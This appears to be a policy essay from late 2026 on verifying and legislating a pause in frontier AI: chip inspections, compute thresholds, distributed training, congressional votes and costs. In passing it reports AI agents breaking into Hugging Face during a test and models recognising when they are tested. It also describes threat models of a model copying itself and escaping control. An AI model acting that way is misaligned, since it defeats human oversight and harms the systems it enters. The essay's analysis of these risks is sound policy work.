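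A country that cheated carefully would keep banned work away from its declared sites and use chips that were never recorded. Intelligence agencies might spot the building where the work was done, but inspectors would need permission to enter. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which cannot refuse. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that no country has ever used this right. An accusation is embarrassing if the site turns out to be legitimate, and a false alarm makes the next demand harder. An AI agreement could avoid this problem by giving each side a yearly quota of inspections that it need not justify.

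### Is a chip training a model or running one?

A complete shutdown is the easiest rule to check, because an idle data centre uses little electricity and gives off little heat. But it would deprive both countries of the AI services they already use, so they would be more likely to sign an agreement that stopped training and let existing models run. Inspectors would then have to tell whether a data centre was training a model or running one.

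One way to make large pretraining runs impractical while still letting chips serve customers is to limit the speed of the connections over which groups of chips combine their corrections to the model's weights. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, one set of corrections is about 2 terabytes. Sending it over a link that carries one gigabyte a second takes about 33 minutes, so a run that combines corrections 100,000 times would need more than six years just to send data. An answer to a customer is only a few kilobytes, so it would get through easily.

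But engineers are learning to train with less communication. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind described a method, DiLoCo, that matched ordinary training in tests on small models while communicating 500 times less. If it worked as well on the trillion-weight model, it would cut those six years to less than five days. Scher suggests that an agreement might have to ban research on such methods because they would undermine its inspections.

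Automated monitors could also classify a chip's work from its power use and memory traffic, but by those measures reinforcement learning, a form of training, looks much like running a finished model for customers. Inspectors might instead allow chips to run only approved models. The nearest precedent is the software that film and music companies use to prevent copying, which people have repeatedly broken.

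The two papers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute can both be right, though they seem to conflict. Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to controls on whole data centres, whereas Scher writes that monitoring how chips are used needs considerable research first. A government can already cut a data centre's power or restrict its cables, but it cannot yet prove to a rival that a running data centre is doing only permitted work.

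### Asking the people who would know

A secret project needs people as well as chips, and few people can advance frontier AI. Scher puts the number at roughly tens of thousands. Inspectors could interview them regularly and ask what they have worked on since the agreement began. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. A state could coach its researchers or hide those who knew too much, but it would find it harder to explain why several well-known scientists had stopped publishing and were never available for interviews.

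Lie detectors would not solve the problem of finding secret projects. Suppose 20 of 20,000 researchers work on a secret project, and a test catches 80% of liars but wrongly flags 10% of honest people. It would flag 16 of the 20 and about 2,000 innocent researchers. Scher thinks inspectors could use even weak signals to decide whom to question further, but at that error rate, fewer than one in a hundred of the people flagged would be working on the project.

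Whistleblowers are more promising, and governments could set up protected channels for them now. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010 under a programme that protects their anonymity. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret state project to foreigners would risk far more than losing a job, so Scher suggests offering asylum to the whistleblower's whole family.

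The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a state can hide a large treaty violation for years until an insider reveals it. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union joined it and then built a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments had suspicions but learned the programme's true scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. A defection that late would be little use to a country trying to prevent a single training run.

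### Limits on research are the hardest to check

In a June 2026 paper, Scher examines whether governments could verify a ban on research that makes AI more capable. The paper lists 28 methods, though Scher thinks some may prove undesirable. The methods fall into four groups: finding secret projects, watching known AI developers, monitoring registered chips, and keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading.

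The central difficulty is that many discoveries need little equipment. Scher cites a study of the improvements behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It found that developers made about half of these improvements with less computing capacity than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. In total, that is around 10^21 operations. Eight chips running at the realistic speed used earlier would finish that work in under four days and cost about $1,400 to rent. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

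But an idea that works in a small experiment often fails in a large one, and several of the most important improvements have different effects at different scales. So a secret laboratory would eventually have to test its ideas on many more chips, which inspectors would be more likely to notice.

Inspectors could require anyone training a model on a monitored cluster to submit the code, then look for methods that were unknown when the agreement began. A state might discover a new method in secret, but it could not use that method on its largest machines without drawing attention. This check would not work against a state with enough hidden chips to train the model elsewhere.

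At known developers, software could scan code, experiment logs and documents, and report only possible violations to the inspectors. Companies might accept this more readily than foreigners reading their files. But the inspectors would have to be sure that the software scanned everything and that nobody had tricked it. Scher also suggests testing models for unexplained gains in ability, but models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and forecasts of how capable a model should be are poor.

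The law would discourage many people even if detection were imperfect. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut the total effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, and calls the figure speculative. That estimate seems plausible for companies, which need investors and publicly known offices, but much less so for a government that has decided to cheat, since it can exempt its own scientists from the law.

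Checking a pause would get harder once AI systems could do the research themselves. A state would then need chips but very few people, so interviews and whistleblowers would lose much of their value. The agreement could delay this by limiting what new models learn, for example by capping computer code at 5% of their training data. It could also set a maximum score on tests of AI research ability, but testers cannot yet establish the upper limit of what a model can do.

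Scher is uncertain whether countries could verify limits on research, and considers secret data centres the hardest problem. This caution is justified, because governments could probably detect a large company that broke the rules but could not be sure of finding a small, disciplined state laboratory. Governments could also misuse the verification methods to spy on critics or suppress legitimate science. In the United States, courts might strike down a requirement to submit papers to inspectors before publication.

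### What START inspectors could see

The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear forces. Under the 1991 START treaty and an earlier agreement on shorter-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia and checked what left it. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The treaties also forbade each side to interfere with the other's satellites and other means of monitoring from a distance.

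New START, which came into force in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors named the base they wanted to see only after arriving in the country. At a missile base, they could choose a missile and count its warheads, which the hosts kept covered to hide their design. Each missile had its own identification number, so inspectors could compare what they saw with the other side's declarations.

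Much of this would apply to chips, which also come from a few factories, have serial numbers and sit in large buildings. Inspectors could count them without learning what a company's models do. The covers on the warheads are an encouraging precedent for countries that worry about inspectors stealing secrets.

Countries can't verify that a rival has destroyed an AI model the way they could watch a missile being cut up under a treaty, because the rival can delete the model in front of inspectors and keep another copy. An AI agreement therefore has to prevent the model from being trained or control nearly all the chips that could run it.

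Nuclear treaties can also tolerate small undetected violations better than an AI agreement could. If Russia had hidden 30 extra warheads, it would have exceeded its limit by about 2%, which would hardly have changed the balance between the two countries. But one hidden training run might produce the system that an AI agreement was meant to prevent. AI chips also have civilian buyers, unlike missiles, and chips used by a hospital can be switched to training a banned model the same day.

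The START nuclear arms treaty took nine years to negotiate, from 1982 to 1991, and took effect in 1994. New START took only about a year, largely because the United States and Russia had decades of experience with arms control by then. The United States and China have almost no such experience with each other. China has refused to join American and Russian limits on nuclear weapons, though it accepts inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If Washington began discussing verification only after a six-month pause had started, the pause would almost certainly end before the two countries reached an agreement.

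Even a working inspection system can stop for reasons unrelated to cheating. New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia blocked their return in 2022, during its war in Ukraine, and suspended its participation in the treaty the next year. Inspections had still not resumed when the treaty expired in February 2026. An AI agreement would need to state what each country may do if inspections stop, because a few months without them could be long enough for a training run.

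### Steps that need no treaty

Rival governments can start by sharing incident reports. Each could publish the serious accidents its companies report, in a common format that leaves out trade secrets and details that would help attackers. This would help developers in each country avoid the same failures and give officials practice at dealing with each other before they had to discuss something more sensitive.

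Rival governments could also match each other's restrictions without signing anything. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from overseas and ships. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar Soviet measures eight days later. Each side acted without a treaty or inspections, and each could have reversed course if the other had not followed.

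The United States could announce a three-month halt to training runs larger than any so far, and offer to extend it if China adopted the same limit and let inspectors visit its biggest data centres. If China refused, the United States could resume with most of its lead intact. China's response would also give Washington better evidence of Chinese intentions than it has now.

An informal pause can end suddenly. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 without a treaty. In September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed with a large series of tests it had prepared in secret, while the United States needed until the following April to resume atmospheric tests. Countries that paused AI informally would face the same danger if one of them used the time to prepare a very large training run. Each would have to keep its own teams ready to resume, which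 would take continued effort but make a pause less risky to try.

A halt to making new AI chips would be easier for rivals to match, because they can tell from satellite images and electricity use whether a factory is running. Barnett and colleagues point out that this avoids most of the difficulty of checking how chips are used. Like a cut-off of chip supplies, a halt would work too slowly for an emergency.

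In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and others proposed a harsher alternative to an agreement, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. States would deter each other from building destabilising AI by threatening to sabotage the projects, for instance with cyberattacks on data centres. Each state would still need to know where the other's most dangerous work is happening, which is the same problem that inspectors face. The victim might also mistake the sabotage for the start of a war.

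## Will governments still be able to act later?

An inspection agreement with China could take years to negotiate, and by then a pause might be harder to enforce. Barnett argued in August 2026 that governments could lose the option to restrain AI, even if they later agreed it was necessary. He thinks the option is worth keeping whether or not restraint is justified today.

Barnett envisions a compute threshold that several countries enforce together. It works only while dangerous models need a lot of chips and inspectors know where those chips are. Both conditions could fail without any government choosing this.

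### Chips that inspectors can't find

Smuggled chips are hard to find later because they leave few formal records. Barnett cites a March 2026 case in which US prosecutors charged the co-founder of a technology company with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. If a chip and its share of the server cost $40,000, that is about 60,000 chips, more than half of what a frontier training run might use.

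Governments could also hide chips. A government that expected a worldwide ban might stockpile them beforehand, and many would refuse to let foreign inspectors into a military data centre. Even a country that had hidden no chips would struggle to convince its rivals of that.

Ownership of AI chips has become more concentrated, which helps inspectors. Epoch AI estimates that five companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But a secret project depends on how many chips it can get, whatever share of the world's total they make up. If the world's stock doubled every year, the amount held outside those five companies grew about 2.6 times over the same period. The world's compute at the end of 2025 was equal to about 15.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, of which other owners held about 4.5 million. A project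 using 100,000 H100s would need little more than 2% of what those owners held.

Many of these other owners are well-known cloud companies, and large sites are easy to see. By September 2026, Epoch AI had used satellite images and permits to locate an estimated 44% of global AI compute at 86 sites (*AI data centers*). A government that can demand sales records should be able to find much more.

### Training across many small sites

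*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two ways to split a training run. A large company can link several of its own data centres, each of which is still an enormous building. Small operators can instead pool their machines over the internet, which gives inspectors much less to look for.

Decentralized training over the internet is growing quickly from a low base. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest models trained this way had used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models. Their training compute had grown about 20 times a year, compared with five times for frontier models. If both trends continued, they would catch up in about five and a half years.

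Epoch AI doubts that decentralised training will catch up with frontier training this decade, because the organisers would need so many machines. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, had enough power at its peak to train a model about the size of GPT-4 in 100 days. Epoch AI also estimates, by rough extrapolation, that splitting a training run across 10,000 sites would take six times as much computing power as doing it in one place.

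Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds that a determined, well-funded developer could evade rules based only on cluster size by splitting training across clusters, but that chip registries, whistleblower programmes and inspections together largely close this gap.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more pessimistic and warns that governments could become less able to physically detect frontier training within a decade. It also reports an objection from the critic Mueller that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require control over all such computing. That objection is too strong for today's frontier, because the leading companies keep building larger sites. According to Epoch AI, the record for a single data centre rose from about 80,000 H100 equivalents in August 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026. In *Could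 decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI expects developers to build sites of several gigawatts before they split training between locations. Mueller's objection would become serious if a small group could reach dangerous capabilities with much less compute than the leaders use.

### How fast does a threshold wear out?

Suppose a capability needs 10^26 training operations today. To find what it will need in two years, divide by the yearly rate of improvement twice. At the low and high rates that Barnett cites, the results are:

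10^26 ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 operations

10^26 ÷ 60² ≈ 2.8 × 10^22 operations

The second number is 1/400 of the first. A legal threshold of 10^25 would stop covering this capability after about 25 months at the low rate and less than seven months at the high rate.

The rates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) explains that the low figure comes from a study of pretraining between 2012 and 2023. Its own estimate, 16 to 60 times a year, covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes refinement after pretraining. Some commenters on the forum LessWrong, where the post appeared, argued that 60 was too high.

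Other estimates fall at or below the bottom of MIRI's range. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates a four- to fivefold improvement a year using two families of Meta's Llama models, but its margins of error run from almost no improvement to tenfold. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach) finds only about a 1.6-fold improvement a year if the amount of data and model size stay the same.

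The table converts four of these rates into numbers of H100 chips, assuming a 90-day run and the realistic chip speed used earlier. The same run would need about 32,000 chips today.

| Improvement per year | Operations needed after two years | Chips needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 3.9 × 10^25 | 12,600 |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 |
| 16 times | 3.9 × 10^23 | 130 |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10^22 | 9 |

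Inspectors could look for 3,600 chips, but they would have no realistic chance of finding nine.

There are two good reasons to doubt the bottom row. First, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that most of the past gains came from a few changes, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. These changes help large training runs much more than small ones, so the paper concludes that progress for small models has been far slower than earlier studies assumed. As the compute needed for a capability falls, further reductions may therefore get harder. Second, the 60-fold figure describes how quickly developers catch up with an existing model, so it is much weaker evidence about how soon a small laboratory could reach a capability that nobody has yet achieved.

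A government shouldn't rely on the low rate either. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the estimates "incredibly uncertain" and says that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change them by almost a factor of ten. It adds that much of the improvement may come from better training data, not better algorithms. If so, a ban on research into new algorithms wouldn't affect a large source of progress.

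### Why deletion is so hard to prove

Once a company has trained a dangerous model, limiting training no longer solves the problem. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe itself, could substantially help to build a model that would, or could do either after someone modified it. He assumes that no existing model meets this definition. If he is wrong, governments have already lost part of the option he wants to protect.

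Deleting the model would not reassure other countries. During training, a company runs many copies of the weights on different chips and regularly saves snapshots in case something fails. Saving one every six hours during a 90-day run would produce 360 snapshots. An inspector would have to confirm that the company had erased every copy and that nobody had taken one beforehand.

Even with tamper-proof records of the training run, rival governments couldn't be sure that a model had been deleted. Someone with access to the hardware might be able to recover the weights indirectly, for example from the chips' power use, and this would be easier for the developer than for any outsider. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Rival governments would have to look for signs that someone was running the model, even on small clusters, since a few chips are enough to run it.

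Once a model was publicly released, a government would have almost no hope of controlling it. Control would be harder still if the model could copy itself to new servers and obtain its own computing power. Barnett cites a RAND report on extreme responses to such a model, including shutting down the global internet and using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics. Even these might fail, partly because some data centres are shielded against the pulses.

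### AI systems that do the research

Limits on research would be much harder to enforce once AI systems did the work, since interviews and whistleblowers would reveal little. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes how recursive self-improvement might then speed up through better software, without new chips. Safeguards that were adequate at first could soon become insufficient.

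The need for large experiments may slow this loop. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports a review by University of Chicago researchers, who found that the biggest past advances took large amounts of compute to develop and test. Scher's evidence that many improvements need only a few chips is compatible with this finding if the most valuable improvements need many more. In that case, controlling large data centres would still slow automated research, though AI systems at a small hidden site could make some progress.

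### Which losses are permanent?

Barnett lists 15 ways to lose the option of restraint and rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

| Rating | Technical losses | Political losses |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Someone defeats the monitoring of chips | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; nobody punishes violations |
| Difficult to reverse | Governments lose track of existing chips or new production; distributed training advances; limits on research fail | Society comes to depend on AI; the balance of power changes |
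| Almost impossible to reverse | Training methods improve; a new kind of AI needs far less compute; someone creates or releases a dangerous model; an autonomous model escapes control | None |

The bottom row is convincing, because nobody can make people forget a published method or prove that no secret copy of a model exists. But the spread of models is more urgent, because a dangerous model can spread as soon as one company has trained it, while a better method might still need a large data centre to be dangerous.

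The rating for existing chips is less certain. Barnett rates this loss as difficult to reverse in his table, but writes in the text that widespread proliferation "might be effectively irreversible". Waiting for untracked chips to wear out wouldn't help much. If a tenth of them failed in a year while training methods became three times as efficient, the remaining chips could do 2.7 times as much useful training as the full stock could a year earlier.

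The outlook is better for new chips, because production is so concentrated that governments are unlikely to lose track of it suddenly. This weakens the claim that governments will soon be unable to act at all, but it doesn't help with a model that a company could finish training next month.

### Preparations that cost little today

Barnett wants governments to start by locating AI chips. Registering each new chip as it leaves the factory is manageable. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts shipments of one major type, the TPU chips that Broadcom makes for Google, at roughly 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026. By comparison, Americans buy about four million new cars and light trucks in a typical quarter, each with its own identification number. Barnett and colleagues add that international tracking will get harder if governments delay it.

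Companies should also have to report what their models can do, any serious incidents and how many chips they hold. Capability reports are more urgent than a perfect chip register, because a dangerous model is much harder to take back than a misplaced chip. Companies should file them before training a new model and again during training, since a report at release may come too late.

A government could test its auditors before it needs them. It could ask one company to volunteer for two weeks of the chip accounting that Dean and Larsen propose, and to secretly mislabel 20 training jobs. If the auditors found only 12, officials would know that the method wasn't ready to enforce a pause. Meanwhile, Congress could protect employees who report dangers, which would cost the government little and wouldn't restrict any research.

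People who expect AI to do more good than harm can support much of this. Winter and Bullock make that assumption in *Radical Optionality* and still want governments to gather information, protect whistleblowers and learn to test models now. They would avoid heavy regulation for now, so taxpayers would bear most of the cost. They also want agencies to be able to update legal definitions faster than a legislature can.

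### Could officials misuse the preparations?

Some of Barnett's proposals could give governments control over chips as well as information about them. He wants new chips to report their location securely and to work only if they do. Whoever checks those reports could switch off a company's computers by rejecting them. A simple register of serial numbers doesn't create that power, but it is less useful against someone who lies about where the chips are.

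Barnett would also limit direct sales to small buyers and encourage them to rent chips through the cloud. That would keep chips in a few large data centers, but universities and new companies would depend on the large cloud companies they might want to compete with. That dependence would begin immediately, even if no government ever ordered a pause.

Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that a halt would require a "significant expansion of international governmental authority," but argue that controlling dangerous AI after someone had built it would require much more intrusion. That is probably right, but governments could still abuse the new powers in the meantime. In 1942 the US Census Bureau supplied neighbourhood-level data that helped the army remove Japanese Americans from the West Coast. A chip register would be far less sensitive than a census, but a president could still use it to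 find and pressure a company that had criticised the government.

Officials might also act too soon. Winter and Bullock warn that premature rules can stifle innovation and lock in poor designs. Barnett argues that governments should prepare early because nobody can identify a point of no return in advance. This is a good reason to build a register now, but the same reasoning could justify a ban next year and a stricter one the year after.

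Congress could reduce both risks by separating the power to collect information from the power to stop development. The agency that kept the register would have no authority to halt training, and a pause would need a separate vote. The law could require the agency to record every search of the register, let companies challenge misuse in court, and expire after a few years unless Congress renewed it.

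A separate vote would take time, which could be dangerous if a training run were already under way. A large run takes about three months, so Congress might be able to act before it finished if it learned of the danger at the start. If Congress learned only when the company announced the finished model, it would be too late to stop it from being built.

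## Is a pause politically possible?

The Congress elected on 3 November 2026 will hold any vote on a pause in the next two years. Democrats won 260 of the 435 House seats, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*. KSL's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats* (2026) reports that they also took nine Senate seats from Republicans and will have a 56-44 majority there from January. This makes an AI law more likely, but President Trump can veto it, and most of the AI bills in Congress wouldn't pause development.

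### Counting the votes

A bill needs a majority in each chamber. Senators can also block most bills by refusing to end debate (a filibuster), which takes 60 votes to overcome. If the president vetoes a bill, it becomes law only if two-thirds of each chamber votes for it again. The table assumes that everyone votes and that every Democrat supports the bill.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
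|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 260 | None |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 of about 175 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 of 44 |

The president's veto is a bigger barrier to a pause bill than the filibuster. Democrats could abolish the filibuster for the bill if they had a simple majority in the Senate, as both parties have done for judicial nominations, but only a constitutional amendment could remove the veto. Congress has overridden fewer than one in ten presidential vetoes, and Trump's term lasts until January 2029.

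The assumption that all Democrats would vote for a pause is also generous. Neither chamber has voted on one, so nobody knows how many would. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) reports that the day after the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari asked for a pause at the top of the party's agenda "on day 1". But the leading proposals the Associated Press listed in December were safety standards, independent evaluation, incident reporting and transparency. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that even the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised Sanders and Casar for their bill to ban superintelligence but wanted "a more measured approach".

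Wiblin names three Republican senators who have led the push to act on AI, including Josh Hawley of Missouri. If all three voted for a pause, its supporters would still be one vote short of ending a filibuster and eight short of overriding a veto. Much milder bills have struggled to attract sponsors. In September 2025, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to require evaluations of advanced AI. By the following June, its cosponsors came from only two states, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, and only one of the 28 members of the committee handling it had signed on. Interest grew after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders in September for a vote on their AI bill.

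Republicans have been more willing to support a power to stop one dangerous system. In July, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. But Trahan is rewriting the bill so that states can keep stricter rules, and she may go ahead without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

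The AI Kill Switch Act also has sponsors from both parties. One of them, Ted Lieu, will join the House Democratic leadership in January. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face break-in, which prompted the bill, began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it.

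### Ways around a veto

Wiblin suggests putting AI measures into bills that a president can hardly refuse, such as the annual defence bill. Trump vetoed that bill in December 2020, but Congress overrode him within ten days. The approach could work for popular measures like export controls or money for the government's testing centre. A pause would be much harder to attach, because many Republicans who support the defence bill would vote against it if it included a pause.

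Congress can demand information without the president's consent, and a majority in one chamber is enough to issue a subpoena. Wiblin wants committees to ask company staff under oath which models their companies are training and how much compute they are using. The answers would help officials design a pause later. But committees may compete for the job. Lau and colleagues cite a report that incoming chairs were lobbying against a special AI panel to protect their committees' jurisdiction.

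The president cannot veto state laws either. Democrats will hold 30 governorships, and Wiblin wants California to act until Congress can. California could probably impose strict conditions on OpenAI and Anthropic, which have their headquarters there. But a ban on training in the state would have little effect on data centres in Texas, and if California tried to extend the ban to them, it would face a serious constitutional challenge.

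### What Trump wants

Trump rejected the industry's calls for restraint in September. On the 12th, Amodei had asked for slower development, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed. Two days later Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", WLRN reports. The following week he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that the United States was leading China "by a lot", according to Roll Call. If the lead is that large, the United States can pause for longer than most estimates suggest and still stay ahead.

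Later that month Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House accord. It mostly concerns internal and external audits, and Trump describes the approach as "self-policing", according to the Associated Press. No signatory has to slow down, and a company that breaks its promises faces no legal penalty. The accord gives opponents of legislation a reason to wait and see whether it works. It could also strengthen the case for a law if the companies break their promise to appoint outside auditors by the end of the year.

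Trump has accepted restrictions when officials described a specific danger. His Commerce Department took two Anthropic models off the market in June. In May 2025 he ordered agencies to suspend federal funding for research that makes dangerous viruses more harmful. He is more likely to agree to a short halt he negotiated with Xi Jinping than to one Democrats sent him.

### Safety rules are more popular than a pause

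AP-NORC, Gallup, the Future of Life Institute and the research group Rethink Priorities asked Americans different questions, and only Rethink Priorities asked about a pause. The table paraphrases the questions.

| Poll | Sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | US adults | Speed of AI development | 64% "too fast" |
| Gallup, April–May 2025 | 3,128 US adults | Keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly? | 80% yes |
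| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | When should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 64% never, or only once proven safe and controllable |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 2,444 US adults | Pause some kinds of AI development? | 51% support, 25% oppose |

Support for safety rules crosses party lines. Wiblin cites a figure similar to Gallup's and adds that almost 80% of Republicans agree. But someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might want warning labels, an audit or a total ban. Support for a pause also depends on how the question is worded. Rethink Priorities described a pause fairly neutrally and found 51% support, while the pollster YouGov found 58% to 61% that spring with different wording. These figures are old, and opinion may have shifted since the 2026 incidents. None of the four polls asked specifically about a US-only pause, the kind Congress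 could order by itself.

It is also hard to say how much the midterms were a vote about AI. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of voters told an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, but this combines two issues that people may feel very differently about. Wiblin thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest reason for the backlash against Republicans. CNA points to the cost of living and the war against Iran, and Vice President Vance also blamed the war, according to CBS News' *2026 midterm election live updates as Democrats prepare to take Congress* (2026).

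### Data centres on the ballot

Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*, reports that roughly 45 communities voted on data-centre measures in November and that about 33 restrictive ones passed. Most Americans had no such measure on their ballot, so Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* overstates the result in saying that most of them voted against data centres. The results do show that people who live near these projects will often vote to restrict them.

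Voters who oppose data centres don't necessarily want a pause in AI research. Landes reports that they were mainly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. A company could address all three concerns by building in a remote place with its own power plant, and still train the same model. Hawley and Blumenthal's GRID Act would require data centres to have their own power source. If it worked, it might weaken the opposition without slowing AI development.

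Republicans are more likely to support a national moratorium on new data centres than a ban on training, though a moratorium would leave existing chips running. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced one this year with support from other Democrats. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) reports that Hawley urged Republicans in November to pass a moratorium before they lost the Senate.

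### Who would fight it?

Investors have the most to lose if a pause makes the next models less valuable. Many voters could lose money too, because they own shares in AI companies and their suppliers through their pensions.

Business is divided over AI regulation, and both sides are spending money on politics. In August 2025 investors and executives, including OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, put more than $100 million behind Leading the Future, a network of political committees that supports candidates who favour light national rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026. After the midterms, Nvidia started looking for Democratic lobbyists. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have authority to stop the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

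Some AI executives are asking for a legal slowdown, which would also hold back their competitors. Trump wondered when the leaders of an industry had ever asked for regulation that could bankrupt them, but the rules these executives want would still let them sell their existing products. Their support makes it easier for a cautious legislator to vote for testing or a waiting period. They would probably not support a full pause, which Amodei opposes. Casar responds that no other industry sets its own limits according to its own appetite for risk.

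Workers are divided too. Building unions want the jobs that data centres bring, so they would resist a construction moratorium more than a pause on training. Writers and actors went on strike in 2023 partly to limit what studios could do with AI. A pause wouldn't settle their complaint, because employers could keep replacing people with existing models.

### What would six months cost?

A pause that left existing models running would be far cheaper than one that switched them off. Anthropic's annualized third-quarter sales are about $67 billion. The table is based on the assumptions that all the leading American developers together sell twice as much, and that customers would be willing to pay twice what they are charged. If existing models stay available, the assumed loss is a tenth of companies' sales, because they have nothing new to offer. Another assumption is that 2 million research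 chips, worth $2 an hour each, stand idle. Those chips represent about an eighth of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count.

| Cost over six months | Existing models keep running | Existing models stop |
|---|---|---|
| Lost sales | $7 billion | $67 billion |
| Benefits to customers beyond what they pay | $7 billion | $67 billion |
| Idle research chips | $18 billion | $18 billion |
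| Total | About $32 billion | About $152 billion |

The cheaper pause would cost about $95 per American, or 0.2% of what the US economy produces in six months, but it could cost less because companies could use some idle chips to serve customers. The other would cost about $450 per American, or 1% of six months' output, and possibly more because businesses that had built AI into their work would have to rebuild their systems in a hurry.

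Neither total includes a fall in investment or share prices. Economists often estimate that people spend about three cents less a year for each dollar of wealth they lose. A $1 trillion fall in American households' wealth would therefore reduce spending by about $30 billion a year, almost as much as the total cost of the cheaper pause. Share prices might not fall. Anthropic's rose when it announced its six-week delay, but a compulsory stop of unknown length would worry investors more.

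The totals also leave out whatever the next models would have achieved. Tom's Hardware reports that after Ansari's post, a man who said he had terminal lung cancer asked her to reconsider because AI research might save his life. Casar responds to such concerns by saying that his bill would not pause all AI systems. According to The Standard, systems covered by the bill could not be "trained, modified or fine-tuned" during the pause. If Congress kept that wording, a hospital could keep using an existing model, but the developer might not be allowed to fix a flaw by retraining it.

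### Two times biologists stopped

Biologists halted some of their own experiments in 1974, soon after learning to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford University had planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into bacteria that can live in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to defer experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, as well as experiments that would combine bacterial DNA with DNA from animal viruses.

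No law required researchers to observe the moratorium, but they apparently did. The letter also called for an international meeting, which took place in February 1975 at Asilomar in California. The scientists there agreed to replace most of the moratorium with safety rules. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and the most dangerous experiments would remain off limits. The US National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the work, turned this approach into formal guidelines in 1976. It later relaxed them as experience suggested that the danger was smaller than people had feared.

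The government itself ordered the second stop. In 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention mishandled anthrax and a dangerous strain of flu, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a government storeroom. Nobody fell ill, but the incidents revived an argument about gain-of-function research, in which scientists study how a virus might evolve by giving it new abilities. In October the White House suspended new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. It asked scientists who already had grants to stop voluntarily. The pause affected about 20 projects at first, and officials soon let several continue.

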